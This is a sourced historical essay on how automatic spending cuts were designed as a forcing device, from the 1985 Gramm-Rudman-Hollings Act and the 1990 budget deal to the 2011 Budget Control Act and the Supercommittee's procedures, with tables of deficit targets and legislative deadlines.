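# The 2011 Supercommittee and the Automatic Cuts That Failed to Force a Deal

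## Automatic budget cuts before 2011

The Joint Select Committee on Deficit Reduction, known as the Supercommittee, was a panel of six Democrats and six Republicans, drawn equally from the US House of Representatives and the Senate. Congress created it in August 2011 and gave it until late November to write a bill that would reduce federal deficits over the next ten years. Congress promised to vote on the bill as written and protected it from the filibuster, the use of unlimited debate to block a Senate vote, which usually takes 60 of the 100 senators to overcome. If no bill saving at least $1.2 trillion became law, automatic spending cuts would start in January 2013. The committee reached no agreement, and the cuts began in March 2013, two months late.

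Few people in Congress wanted those cuts. They were a forcing device, a consequence fixed in advance and meant to make parties agree before a deadline. Such a device is supposed to work by changing the reversion point, which is what happens if the negotiators agree on nothing. For much of the US budget, the ordinary reversion point is fairly comfortable. Mandatory spending, such as Social Security pensions and Medicare health insurance for the elderly, continues under standing law. *Sticky Spending, Sequestration, and Government Debt* (Piguillem and Riboni 2021) describes it as running on autopilot until a new law changes it. Congress must approve discretionary spending, which includes most defense spending, each year in appropriations acts, but political and bureaucratic pressure tends to keep those programs going too. A legislator who dislikes every proposed spending cut and tax increase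 therefore loses little by waiting. Automatic cuts are supposed to ensure that such a legislator loses more by waiting.

Congress had tried this once before, in 1985, and it had five years of results to look back on.

### The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act

In fiscal year 1985 the federal deficit was $212 billion, or 5.1 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). (A federal fiscal year starts on October 1 of the previous calendar year, so fiscal 1986 began in October 1985.) President Reagan proposed domestic cuts together with a 5.9 percent real increase for defense. The Democratic House disliked that combination, and the Republican Senate thought the remaining deficit was too high. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011), seven months of negotiation led to a budget plan that assumed $55.5 billion in savings not yet enacted.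 Congress then had to raise the debt limit, the legal ceiling on federal borrowing, so that the Treasury could keep meeting its obligations. Senators Phil Gramm, Warren Rudman and Ernest Hollings attached their deficit-control plan to the debt-limit bill. Reagan signed the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act, commonly called Gramm-Rudman-Hollings or Gramm-Rudman, on December 12, 1985.

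The act did not itself cut any program or raise any tax. It set a maximum deficit for each year: $171.9 billion for fiscal 1986, $144 billion for 1987, then $36 billion less each year until the deficit reached zero in 1991. Congress and the President could meet the targets however they liked. If they missed, the act required sequestration, the automatic cancellation of spending authority, mostly by a uniform percentage across the accounts that are not exempt. (The word comes from the law courts, where it refers to an officer's seizure of disputed property.)

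Each August, the President's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) jointly estimated the coming year's deficit. If the estimate exceeded the target by more than the allowed margin, which was $10 billion for fiscal 1987 through 1990, the comptroller general, who heads Congress's auditing agency, reviewed the figures and reported how much to cut from each account. The President then had to order exactly those cuts, provisionally on September 1 and finally on October 15. Between the two orders, Congress had less than two months to pass its own savings. The act gave such a bill an expedited procedure in the Senate, which limited debate and amendments so that opponents could not keep the bill from a vote.

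Half of any cut fell on defense and half on everything else, a division Congress would use again in 2011. Suppose the deficit exceeds the target by *E*. Each half then owes *E*/2. Officials first subtract the savings *S* that come from programs with special limits, and then divide the rest by *B*, the spending in that half that remains open to cuts. Every remaining program loses the same fraction:

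(*E*/2 − *S*) / *B*

Congress made *B* small by exempting Social Security, Medicaid (health insurance for the poor), veterans' compensation and pensions, food stamps and several other programs for people with low incomes. It also limited Medicare's cut to 1 percent in 1986 and 2 percent in later years. As the Congressional Research Service points out, each exemption pushed a larger cut onto whatever was left. Sequestration also fell equally on programs that Congress had already trimmed and programs that it had allowed to grow, so a committee that made savings early got no credit for them. Critics also objected that the defenders of an exempt program had less reason to negotiate, because the cuts would not affect it.

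In *Gramm-Rudman as a Deficit Control Device*, Gramm (2011) later told the Senate that the aim was "to have the threat of the sequester force compromise and action," never to trigger the cuts. But Congress evidently wanted some protection in case the threat failed, so it included exemptions. These weakened the threat for the people they covered.

### The first cuts, the Supreme Court and the new targets

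The first cut came almost at once, when Reagan issued a sequestration order on February 1, 1986. OMB and CBO had put the fiscal 1986 deficit at $220.5 billion, which was $48.6 billion over the target. Because the fiscal year was already well under way, the act limited the first sequestration to $11.7 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Sequestration Procedures Under the 1985 Balanced Budget Act*, a history from 2001, puts the cuts at 4.9 percent for defense programs, with military personnel exempt, and 4.3 percent for the rest.

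Six days later a federal court ruled the trigger unconstitutional, and on July 7 the Supreme Court agreed by seven votes to two, in *Bowsher v. Synar*. The act had given executive power to the comptroller general, whom Congress can remove, because the President had to follow his report. Congress had expected a challenge and written a fallback into the law. A Temporary Joint Committee on Deficit Reduction, made up of the members of the two Budget Committees, would put the same cuts into a resolution for Congress to vote on. The first automatic cut survived only because Congress passed that resolution on July 17 and Reagan signed it on July 31.

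After *Bowsher* the targets had no automatic enforcement, and they were getting harder to meet. In September 1987 Congress passed a revision, again attached to an increase in the debt limit. It met the Court's objection by giving the power to trigger the cuts to the director of OMB, who serves the President. It also raised the fiscal 1988 deficit limit from $108 billion to $144 billion and postponed the date for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993.

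| Fiscal year | 1985 target ($bn) | 1987 target ($bn) | Actual deficit ($bn) | Automatic cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 171.9 | – | 221.2 | $11.7bn, kept in full |
| 1987 | 144 | – | about 149 | none |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155.1 | $20.0bn, replaced by a budget deal |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | about 153 | none |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 220.4 | $16.1bn, reduced to $4.55bn |

The deficit exceeded the target in every one of these years, including the two in which officials certified that no cut was necessary. They could do so partly because they measured the deficit on a single "snapshot" date in August, adjusted it in October for new laws, and did not check it again. Some spending could therefore be missed, and a one-time gain counted as much as a lasting change. In September 1986 the Los Angeles Times, in *Minus Again in America*, described the only remaining way to meet the fiscal 1987 limit,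 which was to use a one-time $11 billion windfall from the tax-reform bill to bring the projected deficit down to $153 billion, and then rely on the $10 billion margin. The official estimate came in $3 billion under the $154 billion threshold.

Paul Van de Water, a budget analyst at the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, told the Senate in 2011 that the Reagan and Bush administrations first used optimistic forecasts to make much of the shortfall disappear on paper (*Paul Van de Water, Senior Fellow, on Budget Enforcement Mechanisms*). He said they and Congress then sold assets, shifted payments between years, moved entities off the budget, or raised the target. Congress restricted some of these methods, and by 1990 the amended law no longer counted most asset sales, or most transfers of spending from one year to the next, as savings. But the rules could not ensure that forecasts were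 accurate. At the end of 1989, officials expected the year's savings to bring the fiscal 1990 deficit below the $110 billion threshold. Within weeks, OMB raised its estimate to $122 billion. The final deficit was almost exactly twice the threshold.

Some of the cuts that did take effect were also milder than they looked. GAO, the comptroller general's agency (then called the General Accounting Office), examined five civilian agencies after the fiscal 1990 sequestration. In *Budget Issues* (1991), it reported minimal harm, largely because Congress had increased the agencies' appropriations in the same year.

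The best early evidence for the law comes from the autumn of 1987, when the threat of automatic cuts accompanied a deal. OMB estimated that the fiscal 1988 deficit would be about $20 billion above even the relaxed target, and Reagan ordered cuts of 10.5 percent for defense programs and 8.5 percent for the others. The final order came out on November 20. On the same day, negotiators from Congress and the administration announced a plan to save about $76 billion over two years. The plan promised $30 billion of that in the first year, more than the automatic cuts would have saved. Congress enacted the plan on December 22 and canceled the sequestration.

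### The threat of 1990

Three years later, the required cuts were much larger. On August 20, 1990, the Congressional Budget Office's *Initial Sequestration Report for Fiscal Year 1991* (1990) projected a deficit of $165.2 billion, against a target of $64 billion. To eliminate the $101.2 billion excess, $50.6 billion would have to be cut from each half of the budget.

The formula applied to a narrow base of spending. Defense spending came to $306.1 billion, but President George H.W. Bush had used his power to exempt military personnel, and much of the remainder would pay for commitments the government had already made. That left $121.2 billion open to cuts, so saving the required $50.6 billion meant a cut of 41.8 percent. Without the personnel exemption, the rate would have been 25 percent. Exemptions protected an even larger share of nondefense spending, leaving roughly an eighth of the $982.3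 billion total open to the uniform cut. After special rules saved about $2 billion, those programs faced a cut of 38.0 percent.

CBO's figures were only advisory. OMB's figures determined the automatic cuts, and in October OMB estimated a deficit of $147.3 billion. That still required cutting $41.7 billion each from defense and nondefense programs, or 34.7 percent of the defense spending subject to the cuts and 31.6 percent of the nondefense spending. These rates were about seven times those of 1986.

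Observers at the time doubted that Congress would let the automatic cuts happen and expected it to change the law instead. Education Week's *Budget Summit* (1990) reported that education programs stood to lose $8.1 billion a year, but that most of that money would not go out until the following summer, so administrators would have time to adapt. It added that with the deficit estimated at $170 billion, lawmakers would have to amend the target anyway. TIME's *A Fiscal Fairy Tale* (1990) likewise took another postponement of the balanced budget for granted.

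Even so, the negotiators met under the threat of sequestration. Since May, congressional leaders and the administration had been trying to find $50 billion in savings for the coming year and $500 billion over five years. In September they moved to Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington. Bush then used the threat as leverage in a speech to Congress. He said that if the talks stopped, he would demand a vote by September 28 on the administration's own package, and that if it failed, the cuts would devastate public services. According to TIME, the speech drove the two sides further apart.

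In the magazine's account, his calculation involved the November election and a TIME/CNN poll in which 42 percent of respondents blamed the Democrats for the stalled agreement and 29 percent blamed the administration. A deadline that would hurt everyone can still give a political advantage to the party that expects the other to be blamed, and that party has less reason to compromise. The 1985 design relied only on the pain of the cuts and did not account for who would be blamed.

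On September 30 Bush announced an agreement. *Remarks Announcing a Federal Budget Agreement* (Bush 1990) put the savings at $500 billion over five years, including $119 billion from mandatory programs and $182 billion from discretionary ones. The agreement also raised taxes, which Bush had promised not to do. Congress changed the package before passing it. Bush signed the final version on November 5, and the large sequestration never took effect. The law reduced deficits by nearly $500 billion, with 64 percent from spending cuts and 36 percent from revenue, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Drawing Lessons from the 1990 Federal Budget Deal*.

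One part of the package, the Budget Enforcement Act, replaced the machinery of 1985. Its authors gave up trying to control the deficit itself, which rises in a recession whatever Congress does. They controlled Congress's own decisions through two separate rules:

- A spending cap, a legal ceiling on discretionary spending for a given year. For the first three years defense, international and domestic spending each had its own cap. If Congress exceeded one, a uniform cut fell on that category alone.
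- An offset rule, known as pay-as-you-go or PAYGO. New laws that raised mandatory spending or lowered taxes had to pay for themselves in total. If they did not, a cut fell on mandatory programs that were not exempt.

Savings under one rule could not offset a breach of the other. The old deficit targets stayed in the statute, but officials now adjusted them for changes in the economy, so Congress would almost certainly meet them if it followed both rules.

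Automatic cuts almost disappeared after that. Two took place for fiscal 1991, both by accident, and the larger saved an estimated $191 million before Congress rescinded it. No PAYGO cut had occurred by 2001. Congress avoided those cuts partly by following the rules and partly by evading them. In 2000, with the budget in surplus, it passed provisions to prevent two cuts that the rules would otherwise have required, and in December 2002 it set the PAYGO balances to zero. Gramm complained that Congress had even classified census funding as emergency spending, though the Constitution has required a census every ten years for two centuries.

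### Pressure or escape

The Congressional Research Service comes close to crediting the 1990 sequester threat with producing the deal, writing that Bush and the congressional leaders reached their agreement "faced with this looming sequester." Gramm went further and claimed success, with qualifications, for the law as a whole. Spending growth fell to 4.7 percent in 1986 and 1.4 percent in 1987, and the deficit fell from 5.1 percent of GDP to 2.8 percent by 1989. *Save the Gramm-Rudman Sequester* (Mitchell, April 1990), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, put the growth of spending after inflation at 1.4 percent a year under the law, compared with 4 percent in the first half of the decade.

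These figures show restraint while the law was in effect, but not that the law caused it. Gramm himself described the 1985 economy as booming, and a later Heritage Foundation paper, *Washington's Budget Binge*, acknowledged that economic growth, along with spending restraint, had helped shrink the deficit. Gramm's series also stops at 1989, just before the deficit jumped. He explained that war and recession had "automatically" switched the law off. This is hard to reconcile with the record, because suspending the law for a recession required Congress to pass a resolution, and OMB was still calculating a cut of more than $80 billion in October 1990.

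The White House had reason to bargain in 1990 even without the threat of sequestration. The economy was weak, and the administration wanted lower interest rates. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, wanted Congress to cut the deficit first, as Third Way recounts in *It Can Be Done Five Lessons from the 1990 Budget Summit Agreement*.

The opposite view is that the deal let Congress escape the automatic cuts. A majority of Republicans in both chambers opposed the final package. The Heritage Foundation's *The Results Are in on the 1990 Budget Agreement* reports their argument that it merely raised taxes to avoid real cuts that the law had already scheduled. The libertarian magazine Reason, in *Washington*, also objected that because targets now moved with the forecasts, nothing in the new rules obliged Congress to reduce the deficit any further.

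This view has some merit. Negotiators had been aiming for $50 billion in savings in the first year, while the sequestration would have cut about $83 billion, so the deal looks weaker judged by that year alone. It looks much better over five years, because hardly anyone seems to have believed that Congress would accept cuts of a third in 1991 and then more cuts to reach a balanced budget in 1993.

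The two readings are more compatible than their supporters thought. Congress did rewrite the law to avoid the cuts, but it also passed a large package of savings in their place. The threat probably helped to set the date and made doing nothing unattractive, but it cannot explain why the parties were able to agree on an alternative. The few cases also suggest that a threatened cut can be too small to force a bargain or too large to be credible. Congress accepted the small cuts of 1986 and 1990 but negotiated a way out of the larger one in 1987. By the autumn of 1990, the threatened cut had grown so large that people outside the talks assumed the law would have to change.

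Robert Reischauer, who ran CBO at the time, judged the law less harshly than most. In *Taxes and Spending Under Gramm-Rudman-Hollings*, Reischauer (1990) concluded that many people thought it a failure, but that it was not clear any other process would have achieved even its modest success. In 1993, when he could compare it with the new rules, he told a House subcommittee that budget procedures were much better at enforcing agreements than at forcing the parties to reach them.

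### What Congress heard in May 2011

This history was easy for the drafters of the 2011 law to find. On May 4, 2011, three months before the law passed, the Senate Finance Committee held a hearing on budget "triggers" of this kind. Its Democratic chairman, Max Baucus, thought a trigger could be an important part of a deficit law, as The Fiscal Times reported in *The Deficit Deal that Lowers the Debt Ceiling* (2011). In his opening remarks, *Hearing Statement of Senator Max Baucus (D-Mont.) Regarding “Trigger” Budget Enforcement Mechanisms*, he also noted that the debt limit needed to go up. This made the situation very similar to that of 1985.

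Gramm, who co-wrote the law, advised the senators to make the automatic cuts so harsh that Congress would do anything to avoid them. He also wanted a second check at the end of each year, once the real deficit was known, to catch forecasts that had been too optimistic. He warned that if a country falls too far behind its targets, the deficit begins to threaten the process instead of the other way round, which is a fair description of what happened in 1990.

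Susan Irving, who directed federal budget analysis at GAO, told senators in *Budget Process* (2011) that "enforcing an agreement is more successful than forcing an agreement." In her view, Gramm-Rudman showed that no process can produce agreement where none exists. The 1990 rules held because the President and Congress had already agreed on what the rules were meant to protect. She also recommended covering the whole budget and aiming any cut at the area that had exceeded its limit.

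Van de Water shared her doubts about using automatic cuts to force an agreement, but not her view of exemptions. He observed that the 1990 rules had spared the same low-income programs as Gramm-Rudman and had worked well. He was right that the exemptions cannot explain the whole difference between the two laws. But the 1990 rules also rested on an existing agreement, and automatic cuts meant to produce one may need to cover more programs.

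He also warned that if the automatic cuts touched mandatory programs and left revenue alone, opponents of a deal that included revenue could get their way "simply by sitting on their hands." Gramm had argued for this kind of penalty. He thought an automatic tax increase would punish taxpayers for the failure of politicians, and Congress had never used one. Both men were describing the reversion point, but they disagreed about whom it should hurt. In August, Congress took Gramm's side and enacted a penalty of spending cuts with no tax increase.

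The 1987 revision had let a majority leader in either chamber propose a replacement for the President's final order and bring it up under expedited procedures. In November 2011, Gramm and Mike Solon pointed out in the Wall Street Journal that the new law had revived old provisions for proposing alternatives after a sequestration order. Columbia Journalism Review, in *The Supercommittee’s Avoidable Consequences* (2011), quoted their article to show that reporters had been too quick to call the cuts inevitable. It also quoted a New York Times editorial from August 2, the day the Supercommittee was created. The Times wrote that Congress had used tricks and loopholes to get around the 1985 cuts and would probably modify the new ones sharply too, years later, once people had forgotten the fight that produced them.

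## How Congress chose the penalty, 2010 to August 2011

### The Simpson-Bowles commission

Before Congress adopted the penalty in 2011, Washington tried to reduce the deficit through a commission, with no penalty if it failed. In January 2010 the Senate considered a bill to create a panel whose recommendations Congress would have to accept or reject without amendment. The bill failed 53 to 46, short of the 60 votes it needed, and six Republicans who had co-sponsored it voted no. President Obama then created a similar commission by executive order, known as Simpson-Bowles after its chairmen, the former Republican senator Alan Simpson and Erskine Bowles, who had been President Clinton's chief of staff. A president cannot order Congress to hold a vote, so the commission relied on a pledge from Democratic leaders to bring up its recommendations.

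The commission could send Congress a plan only if 14 of its 18 members agreed. The plan it released in December 2010 would have reduced deficits by nearly $4 trillion through 2020, with roughly two dollars of spending cuts for each dollar of new revenue. On December 3, five Democrats, five Republicans and an independent voted for it and seven members voted against, leaving it three votes short. The failure triggered no penalty because no one had set one.

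Four of the seven who voted against the plan, a large compromise on taxes and spending, later held a third of the seats on the Supercommittee. They were the Democrats Max Baucus and Xavier Becerra and the Republicans Dave Camp and Jeb Hensarling. Camp and Hensarling objected that the plan raised taxes. Four who voted yes were also still in Congress in 2011 (Kent Conrad, Richard Durbin, Tom Coburn and Mike Crapo), but party leaders gave none of them a seat.

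### The debt-limit standoff

Republicans won control of the House in November 2010. The debt limit stood at $14.3 trillion, and the new majority refused to raise it unless Congress also cut spending. Without an increase, the Treasury would lose its authority to borrow on August 2, 2011, and the government might then default. This deadline also pressured Congress to reach a deal, but missing it would be much more dangerous than a budget cut.

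The House first passed the Cut, Cap, and Balance Act, 234 to 190, on July 19, but the bill never became law. According to the Republican Study Committee (2011), a group of conservative House members, the bill drew heavily on the group's program, which included capping total federal spending at 18 percent of GDP and amending the Constitution to require a balanced budget.

Meanwhile, Obama and the Republican Speaker of the House, John Boehner, were negotiating a "grand bargain" of about $4 trillion that would combine cuts to Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid with new revenue. Obama's press secretary, Jay Carney, later said that Boehner had acknowledged offering at least $800 billion in revenue (White House, *Press Briefing*, 2011). But Republicans aligned with the Tea Party, a conservative movement, rejected tax increases, progressive Democrats rejected the benefit cuts, and the talks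 had failed by July 23. The two men have never agreed on what each offered, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Whose idea was the sequester?*.

Congressional leaders then looked for something smaller. Boehner and Harry Reid, the Democratic Senate majority leader, each proposed a bill called the Budget Control Act of 2011. According to CBO's *Budget Control Acts of 2011* (2011), both would save money mainly by capping discretionary spending. Both would also create a joint committee to find more savings.

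Under Boehner's first draft, Congress would raise the debt limit in two steps, and the second would depend on the Supercommittee. ForexLive's *House Speaker’s New Bill Threatened By CBO, GOP Conservatives and Veto* put the first increase at $1 trillion and the second at $1.6 trillion, available once Congress had passed $1.8 trillion in cuts. If Congress and the President did not enact a Supercommittee bill, the debt limit would not rise again. The House Rules Committee's *The Budget Control Act of 2011* (2011), written by the committee's Republican staff, presented this as an advantage over earlier commissions. This penalty would have been far worse than sequestration, since the country would have faced default again within months.

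CBO found that the spending caps in Boehner's draft would save only about $850 billion, less than the first debt-limit increase. Boehner revised the bill to lower that increase to $900 billion. The version the House passed on July 29 also made the second increase harder to obtain. According to *S. 627 (as amended)—Budget Control Act of 2011* (2011), Congress would have to enact at least $1.6 trillion in deficit reduction and also approve a balanced budget amendment.

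Carney said Obama was "adamantly opposed" to another debt-limit vote within months because the uncertainty would hurt the economy. The agreement that leaders of both parties reached on July 31 therefore kept Boehner's committee and his two-step increase in the debt limit, but changed what would happen if the committee failed.

| Version | Balanced budget amendment | If no committee bill became law |
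|---|---|---|
| House draft, July 25 | Congress considers it | No second debt-limit increase |
| House bill, July 29 | Congress must approve it | No second debt-limit increase |
| Enacted law, August 2 | Each chamber votes on it | Debt limit still rises by $1.2 trillion; automatic cuts follow |

The committee's result still had a small effect on borrowing. According to the House Budget Committee Democrats' *Summary of the Budget Control Act of 2011* (2011), a successful bill could raise the second debt-limit increase to as much as $1.5 trillion. But failure could no longer block the increase, and the penalty for it was now automatic cuts instead of the threat of default.

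The House passed the bill on August 1 by 269 votes to 161. Republicans supported it by 174 to 66, while Democrats split evenly, 95 to 95. The Senate agreed the next day, 74 to 26, and Obama signed it within hours.

### Who proposed sequestration

As the cuts approached, each party attributed the idea to the other. In a presidential debate in October 2012, Obama said that Congress had proposed the sequester. Two days later, Jack Lew, his budget director during the negotiations, said that Republicans had insisted on an automatic trigger. Boehner wrote in the Wall Street Journal in February 2013 that Obama had "invented" the sequester.

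The most detailed account comes from Bob Woodward of the Washington Post, who wrote *The Price of Politics*, a book about the negotiations. Woodward (2013) reported that Lew and Rob Nabors, the White House's liaison to Congress, took the idea to Reid at 2:30 p.m. on July 27, 2011, with Obama's approval. His sources were two senior White House aides directly involved. Nabors had told others that "it really was the only thing we had." Some senior Republican staff members did not know what a sequester was, because they had not worked in government during the budget fights of the 1980s. Lew, by contrast, was an aide to the Democratic Speaker of the House when Congress first created sequestration, according to the Wilson Center's *Rubber-Band Politics' Snapback Sting*.

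The White House eventually confirmed the anonymous sources' main point. At his confirmation hearing for Treasury secretary in February 2013, Lew acknowledged that with other options closed, "we went back to" the Gramm-Rudman plan. Days later, Carney conceded that the White House had put the idea forward, though neither man had anything to gain from saying so.

Other evidence complicates this account but doesn't overturn it. Mother Jones' *Whose Idea Was the Sequester?* collected news reports from late July 2011 that each gave a different origin for the cuts. One report, from July 30, described automatic cuts as part of talks between Vice President Joe Biden and Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate. That fits Woodward's chronology, which puts the meeting with Reid three days earlier. Democrats also pointed to slides from Boehner's office, dated July 31, that described a "new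 sequestration process." The slides show that Boehner presented the plan to his members, but not that he came up with it.

Lew's better argument was that Republicans had demanded some kind of enforcement. Boehner's July drafts support him, because from the start they included an enforcement mechanism, the refusal of a second debt-limit increase. Boehner's bill also used sequestration, but to enforce spending caps. The Congressional Record (2011) for July 28 lists its first title as ten-year caps "with sequester," the method used in the 1990 law. Reid's plan, printed in the Congressional Record's *Budget Control Act of 2011* (2011) when the House took it up on July 30, also had a joint committee, but no section imposing automatic cuts if the committee failed.

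House Republicans demanded a consequence for failure, and the White House proposed sequestration to replace the one they had chosen. In *The 'Obamaquester'*, written for FactCheck.org, Gore (2013) concluded that both parties shared responsibility in any case, because the cuts could not have happened without votes from each. That is a fair judgment about responsibility, but the penalty's origin still matters for understanding its design, because the White House proposed it mainly to get rid of a worse one.

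### Why the penalty included defense and left out taxes

The White House said it would have preferred a penalty that included tax increases. In February 2013 a senior official told Woodward that the administration had been "forced to take" the sequester because Republicans would not accept tax increases. Lew likewise testified that Republicans had refused new revenue in that part of the plan. Both officials were speaking in hindsight and defending the administration. Their accounts are still plausible, because when Congress chose the penalty, House Republicans had just passed a bill with no tax increases and had abandoned the grand bargain partly over revenue.

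According to Woodward, Biden and McConnell agreed in the final talks that the sequester would contain no tax increases. In return, Obama got a debt-limit increase large enough to last about 18 months, which spared him another confrontation while he was running for reelection. In Woodward's account, the White House accepted the Republicans' refusal of a tax trigger because it valued the longer debt-limit increase more.

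Woodward also argued, less convincingly, that Obama was "moving the goal posts" in 2013 when he asked for new revenue in any substitute for the cuts. In its *Fact Sheet* on the agreement, the White House had announced that Obama would demand revenue from the committee, whose bill was supposed to replace the cuts. He had agreed to leave taxes out of the penalty but never out of its replacement.

The White House also believed it already had a tax trigger. The income tax cuts enacted under President George W. Bush, which Obama had extended in December 2010, would expire at the end of 2012. The fact sheet called the expiration a "forcing event" that would complement the sequester, because both would take effect in early January 2013. Without a balanced deal, Obama could veto an extension of the cuts for high earners and collect nearly $1 trillion.

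The obvious weakness of this plan was that the tax increase would arrive more than a year after the Supercommittee's deadline, with a presidential election in between. Republicans had good reason to hope that a new president would extend the tax cuts, and Democrats had reason to think that waiting would improve their position on taxes. The spending cuts were also less urgent because they would not begin until 2013. The White House had wanted that start date to avoid interrupting the economic recovery, which was sensible economic policy but gave the committee's members another year to undo the penalty.

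With taxes excluded, the drafters needed another penalty that Republicans would want to avoid, and they chose defense cuts. Half the cuts would come from defense, as under the 1985 law. The fact sheet estimated the additional defense cuts at nearly $500 billion and described the result as unacceptable to many members of both parties. Carney called the trigger "equally onerous for both sides." Lew later said the aim was to create a consequence "so unacceptable to everyone that we would be able to get action."

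The design assumed that Republicans would rather raise revenue than cut defense. A former member of Congress who had voted against the law, writing for Fox News, later called this one of the "mutually flawed assumptions" behind the deal, along with the assumption that Democrats would make concessions to protect social programs. The evidence available in July 2011 gave some reason to doubt both. House Republicans had recently risked a default rather than accept tax increases, and a party willing to do that might well accept a smaller military budget. Democrats had exempted many of the programs they cared about most, including Social Security and Medicaid, from the cuts.

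### What the law did without a committee bill

When he signed the bill, Obama said it gave each party "a strong incentive to get a balanced plan done" by the end of the year. According to Woodward, hardly anyone involved expected the cuts to happen. The White House's one-sentence notice of the signing, *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2011), listed the debt-limit increase, the spending caps, the votes on a balanced budget amendment and the new committee, but not the automatic cuts.

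Most of these provisions did not depend on the committee. The law averted default by immediately raising the debt limit by $400 billion. The White House expected the total authorized increase, at least $2.1 trillion, to last until 2013. The new caps on discretionary spending would save more than $900 billion over ten years. CBO estimated that the law would reduce deficits by at least $2.1 trillion between 2012 and 2021, whether the committee succeeded or the automatic cuts took effect.

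For some legislators this was already a good result. Americans for Tax Reform, which campaigns against tax increases, had praised the House bill in July for meeting three Republican pledges: no debt-limit increase without spending cuts, cuts larger than the increase, and no higher taxes. The enacted law would nearly meet all three even if the committee produced nothing. In the House debate, published in the Congressional Record's *Budget Control Act of 2011* (2011), Representative Mike Pence of Indiana welcomed the dollar-for-dollar cuts and the absence of new taxes, calling the bill "not so much a good deal as it is a good start." Representative Jim McGovern, a Massachusetts Democrat, voted against it partly because it contained no new revenue.

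The law postponed the tax dispute without settling how to measure a tax increase. CBO's standard projections, or baseline, follow current law, under which the Bush tax cuts were going to expire. Compared with that baseline, a plan that kept most of the tax cuts and ended the rest would count as losing revenue, even though some people would pay more than they were paying in 2011. House Republicans argued that this would make it hard for the committee to raise taxes. Carney replied that the committee could choose its own baseline, and that Boehner's offer of $800 billion had assumed the tax cuts would continue. The committee would have to settle on a baseline before it could agree on how much revenue any proposal raised.

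The committee's failure would not undo two substantial achievements, avoiding default and capping spending. But it would end hopes for a larger agreement that included taxes and benefit programs, which Obama and Boehner had been unable to reach in July. The leaders had left the hardest part of their negotiation to twelve committee members with less authority than they had.

### The Standard & Poor's downgrade

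On August 5, three days after Obama signed the law, the rating agency Standard & Poor's lowered the federal government's credit rating for the first time, from AAA, the highest grade, to AA+. The agency said it was "pessimistic about the capacity of Congress and the administration" to turn that week's deal into a broader plan that would stabilize the debt soon. The White House had cited the agency's warnings when it argued against a short-term debt-limit increase, since another standoff within months might lead to a downgrade. The law included the longer increase that the White House wanted.

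The Treasury objected that Standard & Poor's had made a $2 trillion error in calculating the law's effect on deficits and had changed its main reason for the downgrade when officials pointed this out. Standard & Poor's disputed the importance of the error. With the corrected assumptions, it projected government debt of $20.1 trillion in 2021, or 85 percent of GDP, instead of $22.1 trillion, or 93 percent. Debt was large in both projections, but the correction weakened the fiscal case for the downgrade and made it depend more on a political forecast. The other two major agencies, Moody's and Fitch, kept the top rating but changed their outlook to negative.

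## The committee and its guaranteed vote

Congress guaranteed the Supercommittee's bill a vote by law, whereas Simpson-Bowles had relied on a pledge. Title IV of the Budget Control Act set the committee's procedures and deadline, and the rules each chamber would follow in handling its bill. It also lowered the threshold for agreement to a simple majority, 7 of 12 members. The Simpson-Bowles plan would have gone to Congress under a simple-majority rule.

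### Members, votes and powers

The Speaker, the House minority leader and the two Senate leaders each appointed three members from their own chamber by August 16, 2011. The act did not mention parties, but each leader chose members of their own party, so the committee was evenly split. Speaker John Boehner and Senate Majority Leader Harry Reid each named one co-chair, and the two co-chairs hired the staff jointly.

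Seven members had to be present for any meeting or vote, and nobody could vote on behalf of an absent colleague. Approval took a majority of the whole committee, so a bill needed at least one vote from each party. In principle, six Democrats and a single Republican could have sent Congress a bill that the other five Republicans opposed. But the party leaders had chosen the members, and Thurber (2012), in *Agony, Angst, and the Failure of the Supercommittee*, describes the twelve as generally belonging to the party leadership and sharing its views.

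In its August 2011 report on the act, the Congressional Research Service found no specific restrictions on the policies the committee could propose. The committee's bill could change taxes, spending or both. It could also create new ways of enforcing the budget or alter the automatic cuts. The only exception was changes to House or Senate rules, which the committee could recommend but not include in the bill. Standing committees, which normally write tax and spending laws, had until October 14 to send suggestions, which the Supercommittee was free to ignore.

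Joint committees of Congress seldom have the power to write legislation. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which existed from 1946 to 1977, did. Thurber gives it as the only precedent for the supercommittee, but the Senate Budget Committee's *Informed Budgeteer* (2011) also mentions a 32-member joint committee that reported the bill behind the Congressional Budget Act of 1974, the law that created the modern budget process.

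### The savings target and the 48-hour rule

The act gave the committee a goal of $1.5 trillion in deficit reduction over fiscal years 2012 to 2021, but nothing enforced that figure. A smaller bill would still qualify for the expedited procedure if it stated how much it would save. The automatic cuts would take effect only if savings fell short of $1.2 trillion, and they would make up the difference. If Congress enacted a committee bill that saved $900 billion, for example, the automatic cuts would shrink to the remaining $300 billion. Even a modest agreement would therefore have spared both parties some of the cuts.

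The act was less clear about who would decide how much a bill had saved. CBO had to estimate the savings, including lower interest payments on the debt, and to describe the effects after 2021. OMB would carry out the automatic cuts. But the provision that triggered them referred to the statement of savings in the committee's own bill. The Senate Budget Committee's staff thought the bill might tell OMB how to count the savings. If so, members who had agreed on a bill could also have agreed to count its savings generously, as officials had often done under Gramm-Rudman.

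Members could not vote on any version of the bill until they had received CBO's estimate at least 48 hours earlier. The statutory deadline for the vote was November 23, so the estimate had to reach them by November 21, and CBO needed time to prepare it. Thurber uses this rule to explain why the committee gave up two days early. The rule also made late changes difficult, because a revised version needed a new estimate and another 48-hour wait.

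### A bill's path through Congress

Suppose that on the last possible day, seven members had approved a bill that raised some taxes, cut Medicare and saved $1.3 trillion. The bill would have had less than eight weeks to become law.

| Deadline | Step | If Congress missed it |
|---|---|---|
| November 23, 2011 | Supercommittee votes | Bill loses the expedited procedure |
| December 2 | Supercommittee sends the bill to the President and congressional leaders | The act names no consequence |
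| December 9 | Other committees return the bill unchanged | Senate committees lose it automatically; the House can vote to take it back |
| December 23 | Both chambers pass it | Bill loses the expedited procedure |
| January 15, 2012 | Bill becomes law | Automatic cuts follow in January 2013 |

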